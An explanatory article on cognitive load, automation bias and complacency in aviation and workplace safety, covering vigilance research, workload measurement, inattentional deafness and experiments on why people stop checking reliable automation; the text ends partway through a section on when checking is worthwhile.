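# Cognitive load, decision biases and human–automation interaction in workplace and aviation safety

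## What are cognitive load, automation bias and complacency?

Human–automation interaction is the study of how people work with machines that do part of a job for them. The field developed around aircraft, where a crew and its automatic systems share the flying, and researchers have since applied its ideas to control rooms, ships, hospitals and cars. Much of the work concerns three concepts. Cognitive load, or mental workload, is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that their current tasks take up. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less often than its possible failures warrant, and so missing failures or catching them late. Automation bias is using a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing other information.

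A driver is in an unfamiliar city at rush hour. It is raining, a passenger is talking, and the navigation aid announces a left turn. The driver turns left, past a no-entry sign, into oncoming traffic on a one-way street. The rain, traffic and conversation add to the driver's cognitive load and leave less attention for reading signs. The turn is an example of automation bias, because the driver followed the spoken instruction instead of checking the street. Complacency began earlier, perhaps months earlier, when the driver stopped comparing the aid's map with the road because the two had always matched. A person can be complacent for years without harm, because failing to check only matters when the machine is wrong.

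Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice even though contrary information was available, as when a driver follows a navigation aid's instruction to turn past a visible no-entry sign. If a parked van had hidden the sign, the driver would have had bad advice but would not have made a commission error. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a driver who relies on the aid to announce speed limits drives too fast through a village because it announced none.

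Neither label settles whether the person acted unreasonably. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, an early NASA paper on cockpit automation, Wiener and Curry (1980) described a Texas International DC-9 taking off from Denver. The stall warning went off at about 150 knots, as the nose was due to lift. Airspeed and pitch readings were normal, and both pilots had met false stall warnings on take-off before, but they abandoned the take-off and ran off the end of the runway. This meets the definition of a commission error. Wiener and Curry thought the crew probably had little choice but to believe the warning, because they had a split second to choose between a near-certain overrun and an aircraft that might not fly.

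Complacency and automation bias can also be hard to tell apart. When a pilot fails to notice a fault that the warning system missed, one researcher may focus on where the pilot was looking and call it complacency, while another may focus on the pilot's failure to act and call it an omission error. Most authors treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects until a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argued that they overlap and that attention plays the central part in both.

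A decision support system is a machine that gives a person alerts, assessments or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. The navigation aid is one example. An autopilot goes further because it moves the controls itself. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in the system one runs, what it means and what will happen next. A driver with situation awareness sees the sign, understands that the street runs the other way, and expects an oncoming bus.

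High cognitive load can severely impair situation awareness even when every machine is working as designed. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) opens with Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 whose engine burst after take-off from Singapore in 2010. The crew spent more than ninety minutes working through a long series of system messages, some of which called for actions they had already taken. They found a workable landing plan only after they set the messages aside and asked what on the aircraft still worked.

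### Relying too much and too little

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley divided human interaction with automation into four categories. *Use* is choosing to switch a system on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it poorly and make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting it. *Abuse* is automating a function, as designers and managers may do, without regard for how it affects the people involved, leaving the operator with whatever the machine does not do.

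Over-reliance, a plainer and less accusing term than "misuse", means depending on a machine when doing so makes the outcome worse. It covers both complacency and automation bias. The opposite is under-use. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. Both problems are common, according to Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report, and a remedy for one can easily worsen the other. For example, if a manager warns staff not to trust a machine, operators may ignore it when it is right.

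Under-use of automation often has a sensible cause. Parasuraman and Riley traced much of it to false alarms, and blamed designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a dangerous condition arises on one flight in 10,000. A warning system catches 99 percent of these cases but also sounds on 1 percent of all other flights. Over a million flights, it produces 99 true warnings and 9,999 false ones, so about 99 percent of its warnings are false even though the system is 99 percent accurate. The designer can make it less sensitive to reduce false warnings, but then it will miss more real cases.

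### Stages and levels of automation

Automation ranges from a warning light to an aircraft that lands itself, so researchers needed a way to describe how much a machine does. The older approach was to rank automation on a scale. On the ten-level scale that the engineer Thomas Sheridan set out in 1992, the human makes all decisions at level 1. At level 4 the computer offers a single option, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes in time, and at level 10 it decides and acts alone. Other researchers' scales number the levels differently. Mosier and colleagues point out that Sheridan's level 3, where the computer offers some alternatives, resembles level 7 on a scale by Endsley and Kaber.

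A single scale of automation levels also doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be automated to a different level. The cockpit examples below follow Mosier and colleagues.

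| Stage | Cockpit, lower level | Cockpit, higher level | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | A general alarm sounds | An alert identifies the system at fault | A monitor flags a patient's abnormal symptoms |
| Analysing it | One display combines several readings | The computer suggests a diagnosis | Software combines the symptoms into a diagnosis |
| Choosing an action | The computer lists options | A voice commands "climb, climb" | Software recommends a treatment |
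| Carrying it out | The system acts once the pilot consents | The system acts on its own | An infusion pump delivers the drug |

The stages are partly independent. A hospital can let software make the diagnosis and leave the treatment to the doctor, or do the reverse. The driver's navigation aid highly automates the first three stages and leaves only the steering to the human, which helps explain how a person can steer the car yet contribute so little to the decision.

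Stage and level together make up the degree of automation, which is how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to choosing and carrying out the action. The measure ranks systems without giving them a score. If one system works at a later stage than another and at an equal or higher level, it has the higher degree of automation. If one has the later stage and the other the higher level, they can't be ranked, because stage and level have no common unit. Mosier and colleagues report that the US Defense Science Board criticized the whole scheme in 2012 for concentrating on dividing work between people and computers and neglecting how they might work on the same thing together.

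### From radar watches to automated cockpits

During the Second World War, airborne radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for blips from German U-boats. They were well trained and had every reason to pay attention, but they missed more and more blips as the watch went on, so the Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, as the book *Workload Transition* recounts. The psychologist Norman Mackworth took on the study and wanted to know how long a shift should last. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes the apparatus, a dial with a six-inch pointer that moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double step, which the volunteer had to report. Volunteers began to miss double steps within the first half hour or so. According to Noyes, shorter spells of work, breaks and feedback all improved their performance, and amphetamines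 did too for a while.

This research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare signals, gave the later field its starting point, the finding that people are poor at waiting for something that hardly ever happens. Wiener and Curry doubted that it went far enough for a cockpit, because pilots seldom monitor just by watching for a light. In their example of a fuel check, an aircraft flying at 200 miles an hour is 100 miles from its destination and burns 100 gallons an hour. It needs 50 gallons for the remaining half hour but has only 40. Even if every gauge is working and no warning sounds, the pilot has to do the calculation to see that the aircraft will not get there.

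Aircraft automation is much older than concern about it. Hiram Maxim patented a device for stabilising an aircraft in 1891 (Gawron, 2019, *Automation in Aviation*). In the 1970s, electronics became smaller and cheaper, and there were strong reasons to use them. Investigators attributed more than half of aircraft accidents to human error, and fuel was becoming more expensive. Wiener and Curry cite an analysis of one large American airline in which a 3 percent saving in fuel could have raised profits by 23 percent. Airlines also wanted to fly wide-bodied aircraft without a flight engineer, which FlightGlobal describes as a vital aim of digital cockpit automation when it was introduced.

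Designers added warnings one at a time, often in response to the latest serious accident. The Boeing 707 had 188 warnings and cautions, and the later 747 had 455. Gawron quotes the ergonomist Edwards, who complained in 1977 that there had been almost no systematic attempt to fit automatic systems to human abilities and limits. Edwards asked whether rules on flying hours made sense for a job that was mainly passive monitoring, and whether pilots would fly worse when a failure suddenly forced them to take over.

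Wiener and Curry thought cockpit automation might already have passed the optimal level, though they did not oppose it. They credited the ground proximity warning system, which American airliners had to carry from the mid-1970s, with a dramatic fall in the number of aircraft flown into terrain, even though pilots complained bitterly about its false alarms. They also distinguished automated control, which leaves the pilot to monitor the machine, from automated monitoring, in which the machine monitors the pilot. Designers tended to miss this distinction, but an aircraft can have a great deal of one kind and little of the other. Automated control worried Wiener and Curry more because they associated it with boredom, complacency and fading skill.

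### How "complacency" entered the record

The term "complacency" came from people who wrote about incidents, well before anyone measured it. In 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which let pilots and controllers report things that had gone wrong. *NASA aviation safety reporting system* records that the system received 1,464 reports and issued 130 bulletins about possible hazards in its first quarter. The analysts who classified the reports had a category for complacency, by which they meant self-satisfaction that reduces vigilance because the person assumes without good grounds that the system is in order. By 1977 accident investigators were using the word as a warning, as in "Complacency - It Kills", a paper listed in the International Society of Air Safety Investigators' *Proceedings 1977* (1977).

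Trainers also used the term "complacency". Wiener and Curry print a letter from a flight training manager about co-pilots who had spent as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated Lockheed L-1011 before moving to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains. The manager wrote that these were above-average pilots, but they had picked up a "tendency to breed inactivity or complacency", and the airline had doubled their training time on the route. The letter is useful testimony that an experienced trainer noticed a change, but we can't tell from it whether the pilots' attitude had changed or they had simply lost practice at flying by hand.

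Many specialists still dislike the word "complacency". SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, defines it as self-satisfaction with one's own performance combined with unawareness of danger. It also reports the objection that such terms give only an illusion of understanding, because they replace one large word with another instead of breaking it into parts. The objection has force because an investigator who finds that a crew missed a warning may infer that they were complacent, and then use complacency to explain why they missed it.

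In 1981, Wiener asked whether the term "complacency" was useful to air safety and called for experiments. Wiener and Curry had already suggested testing whether a person who only monitors a system detects failures better or worse than one who actively controls it, and whether fairly reliable equipment is more dangerous than equipment that often breaks down, since it gives people no practice at catching faults. Experimenters can measure complacency if they define it by how often a person checks the system rather than by self-satisfaction, but someone must then decide how much checking is enough. A pilot who glances at a very reliable system once a minute and misses a ten-second fault may have divided their attention well.

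### What the evidence can show

The studies that followed used laboratory tasks, simulators and reports from real operations. In laboratory tasks, volunteers (often students) run a few simple jobs on a screen, one of which is automated. Because the experimenter changes one thing at a time, these tasks can show cause, but not how people behave after years of training and with lives at stake. In simulator studies, working pilots or controllers face a planted failure during a realistic session. These studies can show that professionals make the same errors, though the groups are usually small and participants half expect something to break. Accident and incident reports can show what happens in service, including combinations that no experimenter would have thought of. They cannot by themselves show how often a habit leads to harm, because nobody files a report on the thousands of uneventful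 flights where the crew checked just as little.

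## How does mental workload affect performance, and how is it measured?

People make more mistakes when they have too much to do, and can also make more when they have almost nothing to do. Too much work forces them to drop or delay tasks, and too little lets their attention drift. A control-room operator can face both problems in one shift, when hours of steady readings are followed by a few minutes in which many tasks need doing at once.

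### Overload

Overload begins in working memory, which holds a small amount of information for a few seconds while a person uses it. An air traffic controller relies on it to remember the altitude one pilot has just reported while calculating a turn for another aircraft. If a third pilot calls, the controller may forget the altitude or have to start the calculation again.

Early theories treated mental capacity as a single pool. In his 1973 book on attention, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described a general supply of mental effort, in which effort spent on one task is unavailable to others. Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), explains why a single pool could not account for the results of more than 50 studies of people doing two tasks at once. Some pairs of tasks interfered much less than others, and sometimes making one task harder did not worsen performance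 on the other.

Multiple resource theory, which Wickens developed to explain this, holds that people have several partly separate supplies of capacity. Two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same supplies. The theory makes four distinctions:

- perceiving and thinking, as opposed to choosing and carrying out an action
- spatial, as opposed to verbal, information
- hearing, as opposed to seeing
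- focal vision, which people use to read and recognize symbols, as opposed to ambient vision, which gives a sense of movement and orientation from the whole visual field

Wickens also turned the theory into a score. Each task gets 0 points if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The pair then gets one more point for each of the four distinctions where both tasks need the same resource. For example, a pilot flying by instruments in gusty wind (2 points) may need a radio frequency (1 point). If the pilot reads it from a chart, both tasks use perception, sight and focal vision, so the total is 6. If the co-pilot reads it aloud, the tasks share only perception, and the total is 4. The model predicts less interference in the second case, but neither total shows whether the pilot will cope.

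Wickens and a colleague, William Horrey, tested a version of the model in a driving simulator, using three kinds of road and three ways of presenting an extra task. The model accounted for 98 percent of the variance in how much the extra task harmed drivers' responses to unexpected hazards. That figure describes differences among the nine test conditions, so it doesn't show how well the model predicts an individual driver's behavior. The model also predicted lane keeping very poorly, both because this version left out ambient vision, which lets drivers hold their lane while glancing down, and because drivers put lane keeping first and let everything else suffer.

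That second reason is important for safety. People under pressure usually concentrate on what they take to be the main task and drop the others, rather than getting slightly worse at everything. Researchers call this task shedding. Checking an automatic system that has always worked is easy to drop.

Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, observed task shedding in 20 students who guided simulated aircraft along a route, working out the headings in their heads. The students also had to click on visual alerts beside other aircraft and press a button whenever they heard a high tone among more frequent low ones. They guided one aircraft in the first half of each session and two in the second. With two aircraft, they guided no less accurately, but they caught fewer of the visual alerts, and the share of high tones they missed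 rose from about 29 to 46 percent.

The heavier load always came second, so tiredness may explain part of the rise. The students also had a reason to stop attending to the tones first, because their on-screen score fell when they missed a visual alert or let an aircraft stray, but not when they missed a tone. In an earlier experiment with an easier version of the simulation, participants missed only about 6 percent of the tones.

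Attention also narrows, so people take in less outside the main task. Dehais, Lafont and colleagues (2020), in *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance*, suggest that one brain network keeps attention on the current goal, another redirects it to interruptions, and the first can dominate under high demand, stress or fatigue. They argue that this explains some failures better than a shortage of mental capacity does. For example, people have failed to escape from fires because they kept pushing a door that they needed to pull, even though pulling it takes very little mental capacity.

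### Alarms that pilots do not hear

Inattentional deafness is failing to notice a sound because one's attention is on something else. *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* reports an experiment in which 28 general aviation pilots each flew two simulated landings, one in calm air and one with windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction. An alarm warning of a landing gear problem sounded in both, according to *Des pilotes durs d'oreille* (2014), a university news article in ULaval nouvelles. All 28 pilots noticed the alarm in calm air, but 11 (39 percent) did not report it or react properly when it sounded during the windshear. Only three of those 11 had flown the calm landing first, which suggests that hearing the alarm once made it easier to notice the next time.

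*P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* describes two common explanations for why pilots might not react to an alarm they have heard. They may distrust an alarm that has often been false, or the noise may bother them so much that they silence it before working out what it means.

Brain recordings suggest that some missed alarms go unheard rather than ignored. *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms* describes an experiment that recorded the electrical brain activity of 13 pilots in a moving flight simulator. In the difficult scenario, the pilots missed 57.7 percent of the alarm tones. Their brains' response to missed tones was already weaker about a tenth of a second after the tones sounded, which is probably too soon for a deliberate decision to ignore them. *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness*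 reports that, in recordings made in a real aircraft in flight, the brain's response to missed alarms was less synchronized between 120 and 230 milliseconds after the sound.

None of these percentages is a rate for real cockpits. The tones in the flight simulator and the students' task were repeated often and had no meaning outside the experiment. The landing-gear alarm was more realistic, but the pilots encountered it only twice.

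These results don't fit well with a simple reading of multiple resource theory, which implies that people should still notice sounds while flying because flying relies heavily on sight. Wickens allows for some interference, because seeing and hearing still compete for general perceptual resources. But it isn't clear which kind of load causes the deafness. In one experiment, 21 of 28 people noticed an unexpected tone during an undemanding visual task and only seven did during a demanding one. *The unnoticed zoo* reports that another team looked for the same effect in four experiments and did not find it. Causse and colleagues also found that having a second aircraft to guide affected how many tones people missed, but adding more aircraft to the screen did not.

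Among the 13 pilots, a tendency to favour sight over hearing predicted missed alarms, but working memory did not. If deafness came simply from running out of capacity, people with more working memory should miss fewer alarms. Thirteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect of working memory, though Dehais and colleagues cite several other studies that also failed to find one.

### Underload

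In Mackworth's two-hour clock test, detection fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *Underload on the Road*, a paper on partially automated driving, reports that most of the decline occurs in the first 15 minutes. This smooth decline is an average over many people, and individuals rarely follow it closely.

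When people's detection rate falls, they may have become more cautious about reporting signals rather than less able to see them. Suppose a watcher at first reports nine of ten real signals and raises five false alarms, and an hour later reports seven of ten and raises one false alarm. The watcher may see just as well as before but want to be surer before reporting. Some researchers think this caution accounts for much of the decline in detection, but many studies can't show whether it does because they measure only hits and reaction times.

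The psychologist Peter Hancock goes further and argues that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of laboratories, where an experimenter imposes a dull monitoring task on someone with no stake in it. A study of people looking for cancer in mammograms offers some support, as it found no decline in their ability to detect it over time. But drivers of automated cars get worse at noticing critical events, even in realistic tests, so Hemmerich and colleagues conclude that the problem also exists outside the laboratory.

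Researchers also disagree about the cause of the decline. One explanation is that monitoring is hard work and uses up mental resources, which fits the finding that performance often declines more when the monitoring is more demanding. Another is that monitoring is boring and people disengage, which fits experiments in which a more varied or engaging task improved performance. A third is that people's mental capacity stays the same, but they gradually lose control over how it is used, and their attention drifts to their own thoughts.

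This drift is called mind wandering. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports that it takes up 24 to 60 percent of people's time, depending on the study. The paper also describes a simulator experiment in which pilots flew an approach to landing and answered questions at set points about what they were thinking. Their minds wandered more at higher levels of automation, when they had no interaction with the system. Automation had freed them to plan the rest of the flight, but they tended to think about unrelated things.

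Young and Stanton propose a more radical explanation, malleable attentional resources theory, in which attentional capacity itself shrinks to fit demand. A driver with little to do would therefore lack the reserve capacity for an emergency that a standard theory of limited capacity implies. In their vehicle automation experiment, the attentional resources of underloaded drivers fell significantly within the first minute, which surprised them because they had expected some delay.

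Nobody can observe capacity directly. If underloaded drivers do badly on a second task, they may have less capacity, or they may have the same capacity and be using it to think about something else. A drop within one minute fits the second explanation at least as well, since a person can relax very quickly. Dehais and colleagues credit the theory with recognizing that easy tasks can harm attention, but they call it highly descriptive and hard to put into measurable terms. Under either explanation, designers face the same practical risk that a driver with nothing to do may not be ready to act.

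### Asking people how hard they worked

The best-known measure of cognitive load is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate it from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. On the performance scale, a high number means the person thinks they did badly. For each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, they then choose the one that contributed more to their load. The number of times they choose a scale is its weight.

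Here is an invented example for an air traffic controller after a busy half hour.

| Scale | Rating | Times chosen | Rating × times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 960 |

The weighted score is 960 divided by 15, or 64. A plain average of the six ratings would be about 48. A colleague who gives the same ratings but chooses frustration five times, performance four times, physical demand three times, effort twice and temporal demand once would score 36. The weights are meant to reflect what load means to each person, but they make it harder to compare scores between people.

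A single overall score can also hide the demand that matters. *Evolution of Workload Demands of the Control Room With Plant Technology* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2023) reports Task Load Index ratings from simulated nuclear control rooms, where crews followed a procedure for a loss of power to the plant's safety systems. The overall score, an unweighted average of the six scales, was about 28 out of 100 for 30 expert operators using conventional controls and about 31 for 71 students using touchscreens. The experts rated mental demand at about 45, but their low ratings for physical demand and frustration lowered the average. On another questionnaire, about particular mental processes, the same operators rated their use of spatial attention at about 77. The two questionnaires measure different things, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but Lin and colleagues conclude that the Task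 Load Index did not fully capture the demands of the job.

### Secondary tasks, hearts, pupils and brains

Another method is to give people a second task, such as responding to tones, and treat their performance on it as a measure of the capacity the main task leaves spare. This doesn't depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. However, the second task may disrupt the main one, and it only detects demand on resources that both tasks use. The result also depends on how people prioritize the tasks, because someone who decides that the tones don't matter will look overloaded.

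Physiological measures need no extra task and can run continuously. Under stress, heart rate tends to rise and variation in the time between beats tends to fall, but fear and physical effort have the same effects. Pupils usually widen with mental effort, but they also respond to light. Causse and colleagues found that the students' pupils were smaller just before the tones they missed, which probably indicates a momentary lapse of attention. A system that detected overload only from wide pupils would have overlooked those moments.

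Brain measures can be ambiguous too. In *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect of complex, dynamically changing environments*, Dybvik, Erichsen and colleagues (2025) had 30 people, mostly students, play three four-minute games of Tetris while switching off occasional alarms. One game was easy, one was hard and one became steadily harder. Optical sensors on the head tracked oxygen in the blood as a sign of brain activity. In general, activity rose with difficulty up to a point and then fell, possibly because the players were mentally tired or had stopped trying. A low reading could therefore come from someone who is either comfortable or overwhelmed. Heart and skin measurements barely differed between the games, although players enjoyed the hard one much less. Dybvik and colleagues chose Tetris to stand in for work such as running a ship because it needs no special training, but the players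 did not have the responsibility that such work involves.

A computer program used recordings from the 13 pilots in the moving simulator, a more realistic setting, to tell missed alarms from heard ones. It was right 72.2 percent of the time. That accuracy is useful for research, but a cockpit system that was wrong more than a quarter of the time would produce many false warnings.

### Why there is no accepted limit

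Workload measures contain errors, and they can also disagree with each other. In *A Multiple Processing Resource Explanation of the Subjective Dimensions of Operator Workload*, Derrick and Wickens compared people doing two identical tasks at once with people combining two different tasks. Performance was better with different tasks, as multiple resource theory predicts. People rated the two combinations as equally difficult, but heart measures indicated a higher load with different tasks. An engineer choosing between the two combinations would reach a different conclusion from each measure. One possible explanation is that the body responds to the total capacity in use, while performance suffers when two tasks need the same part of it.

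Researchers sometimes speak of a "red line", the point at which demand exceeds capacity and performance breaks down. Wickens accepts the distinction between having capacity to spare and having none, but says that nobody has found a single scale on which to draw the line. The limit depends on which resources the tasks share, the person's skill and what they are willing to drop. In the driving simulator, responses to hazards got worse but lane keeping did not, so the same driver would be over the line by one measure and under it by the other. If the same people try two displays, their Task Load Index ratings can show which is harder to use, but a rating of 60 can't show that a job is unsafe.

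### Does performance follow an inverted U?

Textbooks and training courses often draw the relationship between workload and performance as an upside-down U, with performance poor at low and high load and best in between. The curve goes back to 1908, when Robert Yerkes and John Dodson gave mice electric shocks of different strengths while the mice learned to tell two boxes apart. When the task was difficult, the mice learned fastest with moderate shocks. Later writers extended the idea to arousal, stress and workload in people, although these differ from shock strength and from one another.

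There is some direct evidence that people perform best at an intermediate workload. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a recent experiment in which vigilance declined markedly at low and high cognitive load but held steady at an intermediate level, though they add that the result does not always replicate. In the Tetris experiment, people performed best in the easiest game. This is only weak evidence against an intermediate optimum, because four minutes of easy Tetris with alarms to switch off is unlikely to leave people underloaded.

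Too little or too much dopamine or noradrenaline, two of the brain's chemical messengers, reduces activity in the prefrontal cortex, a region that helps control attention and planning. Dehais and colleagues think this helps explain the old curve. But this relationship is about the concentration of a chemical, so an employer can't use it to work out how many aircraft to give a controller.

More seriously, the workload curve is very hard to disprove, because without an agreed scale for load, nobody can say in advance where performance should peak. A defender can explain any fall in performance as work increases by saying that people were already past the peak, and any rise by saying that they had not reached it. The curve also does not account for how long the work lasts, although the same quiet watch may be harmless for five minutes and risky after thirty.

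Dehais and colleagues propose using two dimensions instead: how engaged a person is in the task and how aroused they are. A bored pilot whose mind wanders has low engagement and low arousal. One who gives up in a crisis also has low engagement, but high arousal. A pilot who presses on with a failing landing is highly engaged. The scheme is still mostly conceptual, but it separates people who need different kinds of help. Giving the bored pilot more to do might bring their attention back, while the pilot pressing on with the landing needs something to break their concentration on it.

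## Why do people stop checking automation that usually works?

People stop checking reliable automation mainly because they turn their attention to the tasks they have to do by hand. Wiener called for experiments on complacency in 1981, and the first to show that it affected performance came twelve years later.

### The 1993 experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple simulation on a personal computer. In the main experiment, participants did three tasks at once over four half-hour sessions. They manually steered to keep a drifting marker on a target, manually managed the fuel in several tanks, and monitored a set of engine gauges. An automatic system also monitored the gauges and handled most faults, but it missed some, and participants had to catch those themselves.

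Some people worked with an automated monitor whose reliability stayed constant, catching either 87.5 percent or 56.25 percent of faults throughout. For others, the monitor switched between those two levels every ten minutes. People with a constant monitor caught 33 percent of the faults it missed, compared with 82 percent for people with a varying one. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

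The total number of failures can't explain this gap, because the varying monitor caught about 72 percent of faults on average, which is between the two constant levels. When the monitor's performance was steady, even if it was poor, people seem to have settled into a routine that didn't include checking the gauges, while changes in the varying monitor's performance gave them reasons to keep checking.

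In a second experiment, the gauges were the only task. People then caught nearly every fault, and the monitor's reliability made no difference. The people who missed faults were busy steering and managing fuel, so the most likely explanation is that they had moved their attention to those jobs. Idleness or boredom is a less likely cause because it should have most affected the people who only watched the gauges, as it did Mackworth's volunteers when they watched a clock for two hours. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also adopted the attention explanation.

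### Does the result hold up?

Real engines don't fail several times in ten minutes. In Molloy and Parasuraman's 1996 follow-up, the automated monitor failed only once in a session, and people doing all three jobs still missed the failure more often than people who only watched the gauges. In a more recent test of a nearly perfect system, 73 people monitored three search feeds for 40 minutes, and only 34 percent caught the one target that the system missed. They had nothing to steer, so competition from manual work can't be the only cause of missed failures. When failures are that rare, the vigilance decrement probably contributes too.

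Researchers also tested whether people missed faults because the gauges sat off to one side. People still missed failures when researchers moved the gauges to the centre of the screen and, in a separate experiment, when they laid them over the steering display. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) takes this as a sign that the problem lies in how people allocate attention and not just in where they look.

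Eye movements can still help distinguish people who miss a failure from those who catch it. In one experiment, experienced air traffic controllers used a tool that predicted conflicts between aircraft but failed to flag one. They were worse at detecting that conflict than when they worked without the tool, and those who missed it had looked at the radar display less. General aviation pilots also caught fewer engine faults with an automatic alerting system than when they checked the engines themselves. So the effect isn't limited to students, though the professionals in these studies were also working in simulators.

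The 2010 review concluded that simple practice does not remove complacency in either beginners or experts. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, suggested that long experience may make complacency worse when a system is highly reliable, as may a more complex task. The effect of experience is plausible because each uneventful hour makes checking seem less worthwhile. Training that deliberately exposes people to failures differs from simple practice and is covered under remedies.

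Incident reports from real flights offer some support. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents reported to NASA's system between 1986 and 1992. The most common error in situation awareness was failing to monitor something, and the most common reason for that failure was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less common reason. The reports were voluntary and the analysts judged the causes afterwards, so the ranking is more useful than the exact percentages.

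### Do people learn from the first failure?

Many researchers expected a first-failure effect, in which people who have never seen a system fail are especially likely to miss its first failure, but then check more and catch the next one. The 2010 review found mixed evidence for this. Each participant provides only one first-failure result, and the first failure often differs from later ones in other ways, such as how long the person has been working.

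Gawron describes experiments by the engineer Victor Riley in which people could hand a simple sorting task to an automatic system. The share of students who used the system did not drop after it failed. In Riley's follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the system throughout the period when it was failing.

A failure may have little lasting effect partly because people give so much weight to the latest outcome. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. After each ship, the students learned whether the adviser had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. The latest outcome strongly affected their estimates, which moved towards the adviser's true reliability but lagged behind it.

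Strickland and colleagues compare several models of this learning. A simple one, the delta rule, works like this:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (latest outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the machine was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose someone believes a system is 95 percent reliable and has a learning rate of 0.2. After one failure, their estimate drops to 0.95 − 0.2 × 0.95, or 76 percent. After one success it rises to about 81 percent, and after seven successes in a row it is back at 95 percent. If that person checks according to their current estimate, a failure will make them more careful only briefly. An experimenter would find a strong first-failure effect by testing them immediately, but might find none after ten more successes.

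### Trust and the complacent personality

The measured link between trusting automation more and checking it less is weak overall, although Merritt and colleagues cite a study in which people with higher trust monitored less effectively. In a recent reanalysis of eye movements during the same kind of three-job task as in 1993, people's scanning patterns were related to their trust in the system's performance, but not to their trust in how it worked or in its purpose.

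A weak link between trust and checking makes sense if workload and procedures also affect how much people check. A controller who distrusts a conflict alert may have no time to verify it, and a pilot who trusts the autopilot completely may still monitor it because the airline requires it. Their answers to a trust questionnaire would wrongly suggest that the controller checks more than the pilot.

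Some researchers have looked for people who are complacent by temperament. In 1993 the team behind the engine-gauge experiment also published the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, which measures how far people agree with statements, for example that cash machines save time compared with bank tellers. Merritt and colleagues point out that most of these questions are about trust in particular machines, some now obsolete, rather than monitoring. The 1993 team sorted the questions into four groups using answers from only 139 students, and few later researchers checked the grouping. Merritt and colleagues could find only 12 of the 16 questions in print.

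The scale did predict performance in a 2001 NASA experiment reported by Gawron, in which 40 students did the three jobs in two 40-minute sessions. Students who scored high on complacency potential were worse at catching the automation's failures. They also steered worse, which the attention account doesn't easily explain, because people who neglect the gauges in favour of steering should steer at least as well as everyone else. Complacency scores correlated at 0.71 with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs, so the scale may have picked out students who are absent-minded in general.

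Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new questions, mostly about what people do with automation when they are busy, and gave them to 475 online respondents. The questions fell into two groups, attitudes to using automation to reduce workload and attitudes to monitoring it. Only the monitoring questions were related to how often respondents said they would check a machine in imagined situations. The absolute correlation was 0.42, which accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in how often they said they would check. Both measures are self-reports about monitoring, so an airline can't use this result to predict which of its pilots will miss a failure.

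### When is it reasonable not to check?

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed failure doesn't show complacency, since even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. The consultancy Aerossurance quotes their complaint that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when poor design may be at fault. On this view, a researcher can show complacency only by working out how often the person should have checked and showing that they checked less often.

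A check is worth making when:

(chance of failure) × (chance the check catches it) × (loss) > cost of checking

Here the chance of failure is the chance that an uncaught fault is present when the person checks. The loss is the damage that catching the fault would prevent, and the cost is the harm that results from looking away from other work to check.

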